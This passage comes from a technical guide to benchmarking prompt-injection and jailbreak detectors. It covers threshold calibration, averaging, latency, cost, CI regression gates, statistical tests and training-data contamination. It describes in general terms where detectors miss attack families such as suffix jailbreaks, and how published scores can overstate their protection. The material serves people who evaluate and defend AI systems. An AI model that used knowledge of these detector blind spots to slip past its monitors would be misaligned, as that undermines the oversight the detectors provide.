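On all four sets, the choice of measure changes which of their detectors wins, but some of these reversals are weaker than they look. The first test set contains only 40 benign texts, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5 percent, and no lower nonzero rate can be observed. On the set with everyday instructions, the leading macro-F1 scores are practically tied. On the NotInject set, DeBERTa's detection rate varied by about 19 points between training runs, which is more than its lead. The Qualifire result is the most reliable because the set is large and the scores varied little, but a buyer probably wouldn't want either winner, since both miss at least 88 percent of attacks at that setting.

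Akinrele and Gowda also ran LLM Guard, an existing product whose injection scanner uses the ProtectAIv2 classifier. On Qualifire it had a macro-F1 of 0.72 and caught 33.3 percent of attacks at an FPR of 5 percent, more than the selected detectors it was compared with. On the NotInject set it caught 0.3 percent at the same FPR, so its results depend on the test set as much as the newly trained detectors' results do. The word-count model did well on the NotInject set, but Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to telltale vocabulary in that set and do not expect it to carry over to other traffic, which is another reason not to rely on a single test set.

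### The prompts that set the threshold

Reporting results at a fixed FPR requires finding the threshold that produces it. Jacob and colleagues chose theirs on the evaluation set, and they write that they should have used separate validation data. Setting and testing the threshold on the same texts guarantees that the measured FPR matches the target. An operator has to set the threshold on texts already collected and then apply it to new ones, where the FPR may differ.

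In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such a threshold is. (AUROC is another name for AUC.) They tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity and one that measures how unpredictable a prompt's wording is. They ran each detector with four open-weight chat models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on twelve families of jailbreaks. To set a threshold for an FPR of 5 percent, they found the score that only 5 percent of a set of benign prompts exceeded. They did this once with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and once with about 1,000 real user prompts from the ToxicChat collection.

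The thresholds set on Dolly worked on other Dolly prompts but failed on prompts from real conversations. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts, flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of benign ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5 percent of benign prompts.

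Chance explains little of this. A threshold set with 200 prompts could produce an FPR of up to about 9 percent by chance, and most of the ToxicChat results were above that. A threshold set with an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts also produced a lower FPR than the one from Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that MTK's reference prompts include some from Dolly. New Dolly prompts therefore receive lower scores than real users' prompts, which makes the threshold too low.

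Setting the threshold on real prompts corrected the FPR but lowered detection. With the threshold set on Dolly, a linear probe on the model Vicuna had an average detection rate of 76.5 percent across the twelve families, but it flagged 16.4 percent of benign ToxicChat prompts. With the threshold set on ToxicChat, the detection rate was 40.3 percent at an FPR of about 5 percent. Reporting the 76.5 percent detection rate with the intended FPR of 5 percent would overstate the probe's performance outside curated data.

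#### Averages over attack families

The recalibrated detectors also had gaps that don't show up in an average. One family of 500 jailbreaks appends a suffix to a harmful request. MTK on Llama 3 had an AUC of 0.918 for this family but caught only one of the 500 at the 5 percent setting. On Llama 2 it caught 11.4 percent of them at a measured FPR of 5.4 percent, and all of them at 7.6 percent. Nearly all these attacks had scores in a narrow band just below the threshold, much like the hypothetical detector with an AUC of 0.92 and no catches. If a suite published the curve around the chosen FPR, an operator could see that allowing slightly more false alarms would catch many more attacks in such a case.

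These gaps were common. Eleven of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a chat model had at least one sizeable family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20 percent. At an FPR of 1 percent, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average detection rate of any internal detector over the twelve families, 41.6 percent. MTK on the same model had the highest average AUC in the study, 0.962, but its average detection rate was 17.4 percent.

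Changing the reference prompts can shift these gaps between attack families. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples that resembled the suffix attacks, then set the threshold again. On Llama 3, detection of suffix attacks rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of suffix attacks, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. A developer who reports only the family that prompted an update could present it as an improvement and hide losses in other families. Reporting results for each family before and after the update would reveal those losses.

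The study tested detectors that read model internals, using chat models that are now old and attackers who didn't adapt to the detector. The effects may differ in size for small text classifiers or hosted services. The procedure applies to any detector that gives a score, and needs only a sample of benign prompts that resemble the traffic the detector will see. A suite should report which prompts were used to set the threshold, and the FPR measured on different prompts.

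### Pooled results and averages over datasets

Most suites contain several datasets and can combine the results in two ways. A pooled result, or micro-average, is one rate calculated over all texts, so larger datasets count for more. A macro-average is the mean of the datasets' separate rates, so every dataset counts equally. If a detector catches 980 of 1,000 attacks in one dataset and 60 of 100 in another, the pooled detection rate is 1,040 / 1,100, or 94.5 percent, and the macro-average is 79 percent. Readers have to check what a source means by "macro", because Akinrele and Gowda average F1 over the two classes, attack and benign, while Goehausen and Sousa average it over datasets.

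At the 1 percent setting, Goehausen and Sousa's pooled detection rate is 95.4 percent and their macro-average is 92.7 percent. Their detector has an F1 of 80.2 percent on one dataset with 125 texts and 74.6 percent on another with 400, but these two datasets make up only about 4 percent of the pool. The pooled rate therefore mostly reflects the larger, easier datasets.

Equal weights can also distort a result. Waibl and colleagues average the FPR of jailbreak detectors over three datasets with benign prompts. One of these, the BET set, has a single benign sentence, which therefore gets a third of the weight in a figure that looks like a general false-alarm rate. Both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 have an average FPR above 25 percent only because of this set.

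The existence and size of a public dataset are poor guides to how often a particular mail assistant receives texts like those in it. A suite should report the results for each dataset, with the number of attacks and benign texts it contains. Operators can then weight the datasets by the traffic they expect, and readers can see whether one unusual dataset accounts for an average.

### One threshold or a threshold for each dataset

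A detector's scores may run higher on long documents than on short chat messages, so the best threshold differs between datasets. A tester can use one threshold for the whole suite or tune one for each dataset. On the dataset with 125 texts, choosing a threshold for that dataset alone raised the F1 of Goehausen and Sousa's detector from 80.2 to 91.9 percent.

An operator usually can't achieve the second figure. Nobody knows which benchmark dataset an incoming message would have belonged to, so a threshold that suits one kind of text also applies to the rest. Tuning on the test texts also fits the threshold to chance features of those texts. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge this "double-dipping" and use their global threshold for the headline result. But in their main comparison with other detectors, they print a retuned result only where retuning improves their own detector's score.

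A detection rate at an FPR of 1 percent is not comparable with a rival's published rate at 8 percent, so it makes sense to adjust one detector's threshold to match the other's FPR. A company with only one kind of traffic can also reasonably tune a threshold for it, as long as it tests the threshold on texts it didn't use for tuning. For a general-purpose detector, a single threshold fixed before the test better reflects what a customer will experience. The results for each dataset then show where that threshold is too strict or too lax.

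### Waiting time and price

Latency, the time a check takes, varies from one text to the next, and the average can be a delay that hardly anyone experiences. Goehausen and Sousa's detector handles about 90 percent of requests in a fast first stage and sends the rest to a slower one. Its median latency is 53 milliseconds and its 90th percentile is 60, but its 95th percentile is 571. The mean is 104 milliseconds, which falls between the fast group and the slow one.

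These slow cases matter more when one action needs several checks. If the mail assistant scans ten messages at once, it has to wait for the slowest. If each message independently has a 10 percent chance of needing the second stage, the chance that at least one of the ten needs it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Most summaries would then wait for more than half a second, although the median check takes a twentieth of a second. An operator can work this out from percentiles for single checks, but not from a mean.

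Text length also affects latency. PIGuard, a small classifier in BELLS-O, needed about 0.03 seconds per prompt on five datasets and 1.1 seconds on a sixth that contains long prompts. Waibl and colleagues list the average over the six, 0.21 seconds, which is far from the time on any one of them. They warn that their times for hosted services include the network connection from one server in the United States, while their times for detectors on their own machine include no network time. Goehausen and Sousa's figures leave out cold starts and bursts of traffic. A latency figure therefore needs a note on the hardware, location, text length and load.

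Cost depends just as much on how the detector runs. Waibl and colleagues ran 1,400 prompts through Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter classifier. Processing them one at a time cost about 13 cents per 1,000 prompts, and processing them in batches cost 0.4 cents. Batching cut the cost thirtyfold because it made fuller use of a machine they were already paying for, but a company with little traffic may be unable to fill the batches. Waibl and colleagues list a cost of zero for one hosted service because they used its free tier, so that figure is of little use to a large customer.

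These prices exclude the cost of errors. In the example with a million texts, the detector with a 1 percent FPR raised 9,990 false alarms. At one minute each, reviewing them would take an employee about 166 hours, which would probably cost more than any of the checks.

### One composite score or separate results

Waibl and colleagues chose to report detection, FPR, latency and cost separately for BELLS-O rather than combine them into one score. They write that CircleGuardBench, a benchmark which White Circle published in 2025, merges accuracy, speed and resistance to attacks into a single score.

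There is a reasonable case for a composite score. A small company may have nobody who can interpret four columns for 33 detectors, and a single ranking is better than choosing by brand name. If a leaderboard ranks by detection alone, a detector that is too slow to be practical or flags nearly everything can still come first, and a composite can penalise both faults. Separate columns also let each vendor advertise the one in which it comes first, which is harder with a composite whose weights are fixed in advance.

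Waibl and colleagues object that a composite score ranks detectors the same way for everybody, although the right trade-off depends on the product. They compare a detector that catches 95 percent of attacks, costs a dollar per call and takes three seconds with one that catches 90 percent, costs a tenth of a cent and takes 100 milliseconds. The first might suit an overnight review of a few sensitive documents but would be useless in a live chat.

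A composite can also treat very different detectors as equal. Suppose its score is the average of the detection rate and the accuracy on benign texts. An eager detector catches 99 percent of attacks at an FPR of 9 percent, and a cautious one catches 91 percent at an FPR of 1 percent. Both score 95. In a million texts with 1,000 attacks, they produce these results:

| | Eager detector | Cautious detector |
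|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 95 | 95 |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 90 |
| False alarms | 89,910 | 9,990 |

The eager detector catches 80 more attacks and raises 79,920 more false alarms. If the two detectors cost the same to run, the eager one is the better choice only when a missed attack does more damage than 999 false alarms. That may be true for an assistant that can transfer money but is unlikely for one that suggests recipes.

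BELLS-O instead shows the Pareto frontier, the set of detectors for which no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This removes detectors that nobody should choose, without assuming any weights. Many detectors can remain when there are four measures, and the frontier does not rank them. Operators can narrow the choice by setting limits, such as an FPR of at most 0.5 percent and a 95th-percentile latency of at most 200 milliseconds, and then taking the detector with the highest detection rate among those that meet the limits.

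An operator who can estimate the costs of errors can go further and calculate the expected loss per text:

The expected cost of running a detector on one input is *p* × (1 − *D*) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × FPR × cost of a false alarm + cost of the check, where *p* is the fraction of inputs that are attacks, *D* is the fraction of attacks detected, and FPR is the false-positive rate.

This is also a composite score, but its weights come from the operator's own traffic and losses. Calculating it requires the separate detection rate and FPR, which nobody can recover from a published composite. A suite can still offer a combined ranking if it also publishes the formula and the separate results.

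## How is a suite run in continuous integration?

All these numbers describe one version of a detector at one threshold, so the mail assistant's developers have to run the suite again when they retrain its detector, edit a rule or move the threshold. Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of running automated tests each time someone changes a program. A regression gate is a CI check that blocks a change when a measured score gets worse by more than a set amount.

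Most software tests check for one right answer, but even a working detector makes some mistakes. The gate therefore has to determine whether a small increase in mistakes since the last run means that the detector has got worse. This comparison requires enough texts and two runs that differ only in the change under test.

### From a proposed change to a verdict

The pipeline starts when a programmer proposes a change. A CI server fetches the test set and computes its hash, a short string that changes if any character of the texts or labels changes. If the hash doesn't match the recorded one, the run stops. A dataset's name doesn't identify its version, because the owners can correct labels or remove entries. Langfuse (2026), a company whose software tests LLM applications, shows a workflow that specifies the version by giving a date and time along with the dataset's name.

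*Injec Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, has a results table with columns for the dataset revision, the threshold, the version of the test software and possible contamination (test texts in the training data). The revision is listed as "unspecified". The table gives the InjecGuard detector a false positive rate of 8.42105 percent on NotInject, which has 339 sentences. No whole number of false alarms out of 339 produces that rate, but 8 out of 95 does. The testers probably used only part of the set, and the table doesn't show which part.

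The pipeline also fixes the seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, and records everything that could alter a verdict, including a hash of the detector's files, the threshold, any prompt, and how the software splits long texts. Product names alone don't reliably identify a detector. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) scored texts with two detectors, InjecGuard and PIGuard, and got identical results on every text.

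The detector then scores each text, and the pipeline writes one line per text to a file, with the label, the raw score, the time taken and any error. The pipeline computes the metrics from this file. Developers can later try another threshold or look up which texts' classifications changed, without running the detector again. Goehausen and Sousa store intermediate results this way when they test Gate AI, the detector made by their company, Constellation Network.

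Published figures need a link to the stored run as well. In their preprint of 27 May 2026, Goehausen and Sousa give Gate AI an accuracy of 97.3 percent on NotInject, or 9 false alarms. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026), a post dated one day earlier, gives a false-positive rate of 2.06 percent, or 7 false alarms. On 971 benign prompts from the WildGuard collection, the preprint reports 14 false alarms and the post reports 10. Both publications attribute their figures to the same global threshold. The figures presumably come from different runs, and a run number beside each would have shown whether they do.

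In the last step, the pipeline compares the metrics with those of the last accepted run and passes or blocks the change. The result reaches the CI server as an exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, returns 100 when a test fails or the pass rate is too low, and 1 for any other error, according to its *Command line* documentation. The separate codes let a team distinguish a worse detector from a broken test.

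Comparing each run only with the last accepted one can miss a slow decline. If the gate allows the detection rate to drop by half a point, ten changes in a row can each lower it by 0.4 points and pass, for a total drop of four points. Also comparing each run with the last release would catch this.

### Each change, each night and each release

| When | What to run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each proposed change | A fixed sample of attacks, ordinary texts and hard negatives, plus every failure the team has fixed before | A programmer is waiting for the result |
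| Each night | The whole suite, including slow or expensive detectors, even if nobody changed the code | It takes too long for every change, and hosted detectors can change on their own |
| Each release | Checks that require retraining, a test set that developers don't otherwise see, and latency under load | These checks cost the most, and the hidden set loses value each time the team uses it |

Running time largely determines what fits in the first row. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) demonstrates EvalHub, an open-source platform on which a benchmark is a preset list of datasets and metrics. On a laptop, the injection benchmark took about a minute for a filter that looks for fixed text patterns and just under three minutes for a small classifier, which averaged 122 milliseconds per text. At that speed, the classifier would take about 25 minutes to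 check the 12,111 texts in Gate AI's evaluation one at a time.

Braintrust, another testing platform, suggests running a small sample of cases for each proposed change and the full suite when the change is merged into the main program. Its example uses the first 20 cases, which can show that the detector starts and returns verdicts but are far too few to measure an error rate. The documentation of eval-harness, a small testing tool, recommends free offline metrics for each change and language models as judges only in nightly or release runs.

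Money matters less than time if the detector runs on the team's own machine. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured for Qwen3Guard, checking 12,111 texts would cost $1.57 one at a time or about 5 cents in batches. A test run can fill its batches because all the texts are available from the start, so fifty runs a day would cost about $2.40 instead of $79. A hosted service charges its usual price for test texts, which is a good reason to test it only at night.

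The release run has to start before the release so that a poor result can hold the version back. AInvirion, which publishes a benchmark for detectors, gives a sample workflow that starts only when someone publishes a new version. This produces a dated record for each version, but too late to stop its release.

### What documented pipelines do

A pipeline can test the detector alone or the whole application with the detector switched on, as Promptfoo's *Testing and Validating Guardrails* explains. The open-source detector ctxsentry, which works mainly by fixed rules, has its own CI test. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* runs detectors on a file of labelled texts. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* gives ready-made workflows for applications.

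| Documentation | What it tests | When | What fails the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| ctxsentry | Its own detector, on 20 malicious and 25 benign cases | In CI | Any regression |
| OpenAI | A configured detector, on the user's labelled texts | When a user starts it | No built-in rule described |
| Red Hat | A configured detector, on public datasets | When a user starts it | No built-in rule described |
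| Promptfoo | Usually a whole application | On changes to prompts or settings, with attack scans daily | Any failed test, or a pass rate below 95 percent |

ctxsentry can afford a strict rule because it uses no language model and no network, so the same text always gets the same verdict. If a result changes, the cause is in the code or the test cases.

The OpenAI tool writes one file with the result for each text and another with the metrics. Its benchmark mode adds AUC, precision at fixed levels of recall, and latency. A team could write a short script that reads the metrics and returns an exit code. By default the tool times only 25 samples, so a 95th-percentile latency would depend on the slowest one or two.

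Promptfoo's 95 percent rule comes from a sample script and treats all tests alike. On the mail assistant's test of 200 attacks and 800 benign messages, it would accept a detector that missed 50 attacks, a quarter of them, as long as it raised no false alarms. The script also calculates the pass rate as successes divided by successes plus failures, which leaves out tests that ended in an error. The rate could therefore stay above 95 percent even if half of the calls to a hosted detector timed out. A gate needs separate limits for missed attacks, false alarms and errors.

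Promptfoo's *Guardrails* warns of a similar problem. The tool reads the detector's verdict from the application's response and counts the text as unflagged if there is no verdict, so benign messages pass even if the detector never ran. Known attacks in the same suite would expose the fault, because they fail when no flag arrives. Promptfoo advises developers to report a timeout as an error, since recording it as "not flagged" would count a fault as a pass. An optional setting for attack scans counts every flagged attack as blocked, so the whole run can succeed even if the detector only logs its alarms and the unsafe answers still reach the user.

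The daily attack scans can generate new attacks on each run. This may reveal weaknesses that a fixed set misses, but a lower score the next day may only mean that the new attacks were harder. To compare versions, a team can use Promptfoo to rerun previously generated attacks. Promptfoo's sample commands fetch its latest release, which suits a demonstration, but for a regression gate a team should pin the Promptfoo release as well as the attacks.

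Other tools measure the application as a whole. In a test by DataRobot, each attack tries to make an agent print a certain string. If the string appears in the reply, the attack succeeded, and a case without such a string is inconclusive. The rule needs no judge, but an attack may fail because the model ignored it, even though the detector missed it. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a tool that measures how often a protected application complies with its policies. In NVIDIA's example, a first layer of checks raised detection of violations from 75 to 83 percent and added about half a second of latency. EvalHub also connects to garak, NVIDIA's program for probing language models for weaknesses. When results on one of these application tests get worse, developers still need to test the detector alone to find out whether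 it is responsible.

### The Gate AI harness

Goehausen and Sousa describe Gate AI's pipeline in far more detail than most vendors describe theirs. Their preprint is about their own product, so it is better evidence of how to build a pipeline than of how well the detector works.

The software trains and tests the detector on the same 16 public datasets and uses cross-validation to keep training and test texts apart. It divides the texts into five parts, called folds. It trains on four folds, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every text has a score from a model that did not train on it. Within each training set, it reserves 15 percent of the texts to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold.

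| Check | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the loading code and sample limit | An edit to the code that assembles the test set | A change in the rows that the code downloads |
| Fixed seed and stored results | Accidental differences between runs | A seed that happened to be lucky |
| Folds grouped by near-duplicates | Scores inflated by copies of training texts | Paraphrases and translations |
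| Retraining on shuffled labels | A fault that lets training see a test text's own label | Near-duplicates, or test texts in the base model's training data |
| Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) | Reliance on the habits of a single dataset | Habits that public datasets share |
| Bootstrap intervals | Differences that the choice of texts could explain | Wrong labels and unrepresentative texts |

Goehausen and Sousa write that the same loading code and sample limit always produce an identical test set, but this holds only if the downloaded files stay the same. If a dataset's owner corrects fifty labels and the code fetches the current version, the test will change without changing the hash. A hash of the assembled rows would detect the change.

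#### Near-duplicates

When an attack is in one fold and a slightly edited copy is in another, the detector has in effect seen the test text during training. To find such pairs, the harness cuts each text into overlapping pieces of five characters and compares the sets of pieces. For texts with sets *A* and *B*, the Jaccard similarity is

J = (pieces in both *A* and *B*) / (pieces in *A* or *B* or both).

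The harness aims to group texts that have a similarity of at least 0.8, and keeps each group within one fold. For example, two texts with 100 different pieces each, 90 of them shared, have a similarity of 90 / 110, or 0.82. Comparing every pair of the 12,111 texts directly would require about 73 million comparisons, so the harness uses MinHash, which finds likely matches from short summaries of each text's set of pieces.

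Goehausen and Sousa take their published headline figures from folds that ignore near-duplicates, and also run these grouped folds to see how much F1 falls. They call the difference a leakage premium but do not report its size. An earlier revision of the check also let the share of attacks vary between folds, which mixed a second effect into the difference, but they have since corrected this. They acknowledge that the method does not link aggressive paraphrases, translations or encoded versions of an attack. A more cautious vendor would take the headline figures from the grouped folds, which Goehausen and Sousa already run.

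#### Shuffled labels

This check assigns labels to texts at random, leaving nothing to learn. In the preprint's version, the harness scores the detector's existing verdicts against the shuffled labels. The result will be close to chance whether or not the pipeline has a fault, because random labels have no connection to those verdicts. A useful version retrains the detector on the shuffled labels and tests it on held-out texts. If the detector beats chance, information about the test labels must have leaked into training.

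The two publications differ on which version produced the result. Goehausen and Sousa describe the version that reuses the existing verdicts and mention retraining as an option outside the lightweight CI check, while Constellation Network writes that it retrained the final classifier. The numbers fit retraining better. The existing verdicts flag roughly 70 to 73 percent of the texts, which would give an F1 in the low seventies by chance. The reported F1 is 84.44 percent, the same as flagging every text would give, and a classifier trained on random labels could easily end up flagging everything when most of the labels are "attack".

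The reported AUC is 0.5146, compared with 0.5 for chance. With about 8,850 attacks and 3,260 benign texts, one random shuffle typically moves the AUC about 0.006 away from 0.5, so 0.5146 is a little high, though it may be an accident. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times would show how unusual it is.

#### Leaving out one dataset

In a LODO run, the harness trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. According to Constellation Network, the pooled F1 was 94.6 percent, compared with 97.4 percent in ordinary cross-validation. These scores imply that the detector made about 11 errors for every 100 attacks it caught in the LODO run, up from about 5 in the ordinary test. F1 alone does not show whether the extra errors were missed attacks or false alarms.

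Constellation Network retrained only the last stage of the detector for this leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test. If earlier stages learned from the left-out dataset, the 94.6 percent is too favourable. The left-out dataset may also share prompts with the others. An average over known public datasets can't bound the loss on a company's mail, although Goehausen and Sousa say the LODO average bounds the loss on unfamiliar data. LODO is still a better test than random folds, because in earlier research cited by Liu, scores were inflated when training and test texts came from the same source.

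#### Thresholds and intervals

Each of the five folds also produced its own threshold for the highest F1. These thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which Goehausen and Sousa call "tight clustering". The F1 scores are close, between 98.5 and 98.7 percent, so F1 barely depends on the threshold here. But the FPR could still vary considerably across the same range, and a team that has promised customers a low FPR should check directly how stable it is.

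The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular texts in the test set. The harness draws texts at random from the set, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results. Without repeats, the range would be too narrow. For one dataset with 400 texts, Goehausen and Sousa also drew smaller samples of 380 and obtained an F1 range of 83.7 to 85.4 percent. This narrow range suggests that they drew without repeats, so that any two samples shared almost all of their texts. The range for 380 new texts would be roughly four times as wide.

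Bootstrapping finished scores doesn't show how much a detector varies when developers retrain it with another seed. That variation was large for one of Akinrele and Gowda's detectors, so a release test of a newly trained detector should include several seeds. Cross-validation trains a separate model for each fold, so it evaluates a training method. The Gate AI that customers use has additional training on internal data. A release pipeline should therefore also run the exact files that customers will get on a fixed test set.

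### How many texts does a gate need?

Suppose the mail assistant's detector has an FPR of 1 percent, and the team wants to know if a change doubles it. If each run uses a fresh sample of benign messages, the number needed per run is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference that isn't there to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real one, which statisticians call the power of the test. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the formula gives about 2,300 benign messages per run. Even then, the gate would overlook one doubling in five.

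Many suites are smaller. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them attacks. If two independent runs each use 500 benign texts, the chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate (FPR) from 1 to 2 percent is only about one in four. ctxsentry's test reports no false alarms on 25 benign cases, but a detector with a true FPR of 11 percent would also produce none about 5 percent of the time.

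A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. Gate AI's 9 false alarms among the 339 NotInject sentences give an FPR of 2.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.4 to 5.0 percent. For the 7 false alarms in the company's post, the interval is 1.0 to 4.2 percent. These intervals show that neither count gives a precise FPR for other sentences of this kind. Their overlap does not explain why the counts differ, because both publications used the same sentences.

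These calculations assume that the texts are independent, so a suite with many near-duplicates has an effective sample size much smaller than its row count. Grouping near-duplicates, as Goehausen and Sousa do for folds, would help if the bootstrap drew whole groups instead of single texts.

### Comparing two runs text by text

A gate needs fewer texts if it runs the old and new versions on the same ones. Most verdicts will match, and only those that differ show which version is better. In this hypothetical comparison, both versions of the mail assistant's detector classify 2,300 benign messages.

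| | New version flags | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 19 | 4 |
| Old version passes | 12 | 2,265 |

The FPR rose from 23 to 31 false alarms, or from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. The change added 12 false alarms and repaired 4. McNemar's test ignores the messages on which the versions agree and asks how surprising a split of 12 to 4 would be if each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

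p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] / 2¹⁶ = 5,034 / 65,536 ≈ 0.077,

where C(16,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 16 changed messages. At the usual 5 percent level, the gate would let the change through. With one more new false alarm, 13 against 4, p would be 0.049 and the gate would block it. A test that treated the two runs as unrelated samples would give a p of about 0.27 for the 12-to-4 split, so pairing the messages makes the comparison much more sensitive.

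A team that only wants to stop deterioration could use a one-sided test, which counts only splits that show worse performance. This halves p to about 0.038 and blocks the change. Either rule is defensible, but the team has to choose before it sees the result.

A p of 0.077 is weak evidence that the change does harm, but it doesn't show that the change is harmless. With only 16 changed messages, someone can read them all. If all 12 new false alarms are customer complaints, the team should probably hold the change regardless of the p-value. A sensible gate would have a third result, between pass and fail, that sends such cases to a person. It would also set a fixed ceiling on the FPR, because a series of statistically insignificant increases can add up to an unacceptable rate.

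Testing each dataset separately raises the chance of blocking a harmless change. If a gate tests 16 datasets at the 5 percent significance level, a change that makes nothing worse can fail at least one test up to 56 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), assuming the tests are independent. The team can use a stricter level for each dataset, or block only on the pooled result and review any dataset that fails its own test.

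Langfuse documents two rules that need no statistics. A team can require every case on a list to pass, or it can require only that cases that passed in the approved baseline still pass, which allows known failures to remain. Both rules suit a short list of attacks that the detector must never miss again. On a large set, they are too strict for any detector whose verdicts vary between runs. If each of 1,000 passing cases has a 0.5 percent chance of failing at random, the second rule will block 99 percent of harmless changes.

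### Hosted detectors and verdicts that vary

The provider of a hosted detector can replace it at any time. If the suite runs only when the customer's code changes, the team could mistakenly attribute the effects of the provider's update to the next programmer's change. Running the suite every night avoids this. If 60 of 1,000 verdicts differ from the night before, and neither the team's code nor the test set has changed, the provider probably changed the detector.

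Cached responses can hide such an update. Promptfoo's CI examples cache responses for 24 hours to save money, so a run that reads from the cache checks the detector's earlier responses instead of new ones. Promptfoo also shows a command for checking verdicts with the cache off, and nightly runs of hosted detectors should turn it off too.

When the team changes its own code, it should run the old and new code against the hosted service on the same day, so that both are tested on the same version of the service. Comparing the new code with a stored run from last month would mix the effect of the code change with that of any change in the service. Running both doubles the number of requests. The team can't rerun a version of the service that the provider has withdrawn, so the stored verdicts are the only record of how that version behaved.

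Some detectors, especially general language models that write out an answer, give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. The team can measure this by running the unchanged detector twice. If 10 verdicts change between those runs, then 12 changes from a new version, about half in each direction, are not unusual. McNemar's test tolerates such noise because random changes should go in both directions about equally often.

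Repeating each check and taking the majority verdict reduces the noise but can misrepresent how the product performs. If a detector misses a certain attack 10 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, the majority of three attempts misses it only 2.8 percent of the time. An operator who calls the detector once per message will still miss the attack 10 percent of the time. The suite should report the average over single attempts unless the product itself takes a majority vote.

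### Developers who see the suite every day

A suite that runs on every change gradually comes to guide what developers fix, which is partly its purpose. But it also lets chance influence which version they choose. If a team tests 20 variants of a detector on 500 attacks, and every variant truly catches 90 percent of attacks, chance moves each result by about 1.3 points. The best of the 20 would score around 92.5 percent if their errors were independent. Variants of one detector share most of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the team still picks the winner partly by luck each time.

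Training a detector on a benchmark's texts can have a much larger effect. Liu found 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA injection benchmark in PIGuard's published training data. At an FPR of 1 percent, PIGuard caught 95.1 percent of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo. The training data may not explain the whole difference, since the two benchmarks also look very different. But a team that ran only BIPIA would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

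The usual remedy is to keep a second test set hidden from developers and run it only before a release. The pipeline should return little more than pass or fail from this set, because detailed results would let developers tune to it as well. Someone outside the development team has to investigate failures and replace texts once their content becomes known. New attacks from real traffic can go into the hidden set first. If a release fails on one of these attacks, the team can then move that attack to the daily suite to detect the same mistake in later versions, though it no longer shows how the detector handles unfamiliar attacks.

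## Does a good score carry over to prompts the detector has not seen?

Developers often set aside a random fifth of their collected texts as a hidden test set. The detector never trains on these texts, but it trains on others from the same sources. Suppose the mail assistant's developers take their attacks from a contest and their benign messages from a company archive. If most contest entries are shorter than 60 words and most archived messages are longer, a detector can score very well just by flagging short messages. It will score equally well on the hidden fifth, because the lengths differ in the same way there. Once installed, it would flag "Thanks, see you at three" and pass an injection in a long newsletter.

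A detector can also predict the label from a prompt's wording without recognising the attack itself. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the suffix attacks in a public release all contain the same underlying request, so a detector could catch all of them by recognising that request. They built another version with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without the suffixes.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

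*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much a detector's score is inflated when its training and test texts come from the same source. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts in total, 47 percent of which are attacks. The texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool results, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary prompts and office mail. The detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

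In five-fold cross-validation, the training and test folds both contain texts from the same dataset. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) rounds, in which the detector is tested on a dataset left out of its training. Two of the datasets share a system prompt about a secret password, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds. For one base model, the AUC over all texts was 8.4 points lower in LODO (0.912) than in cross-validation (0.996). Across four base models, including that one, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

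Six datasets come with an official test part, which allows a comparison for each.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

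The two accuracy columns use different samples, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron row matters most for the mail assistant. Enron consists of benign office emails, so every error is a false alarm. A probe trained on other Enron emails flagged 0.8 percent of the test emails, while a probe trained without Enron emails flagged 17.4 percent. No public dataset contains the company's own mail, so the false-alarm rate on that mail could easily be closer to 17.4 percent.

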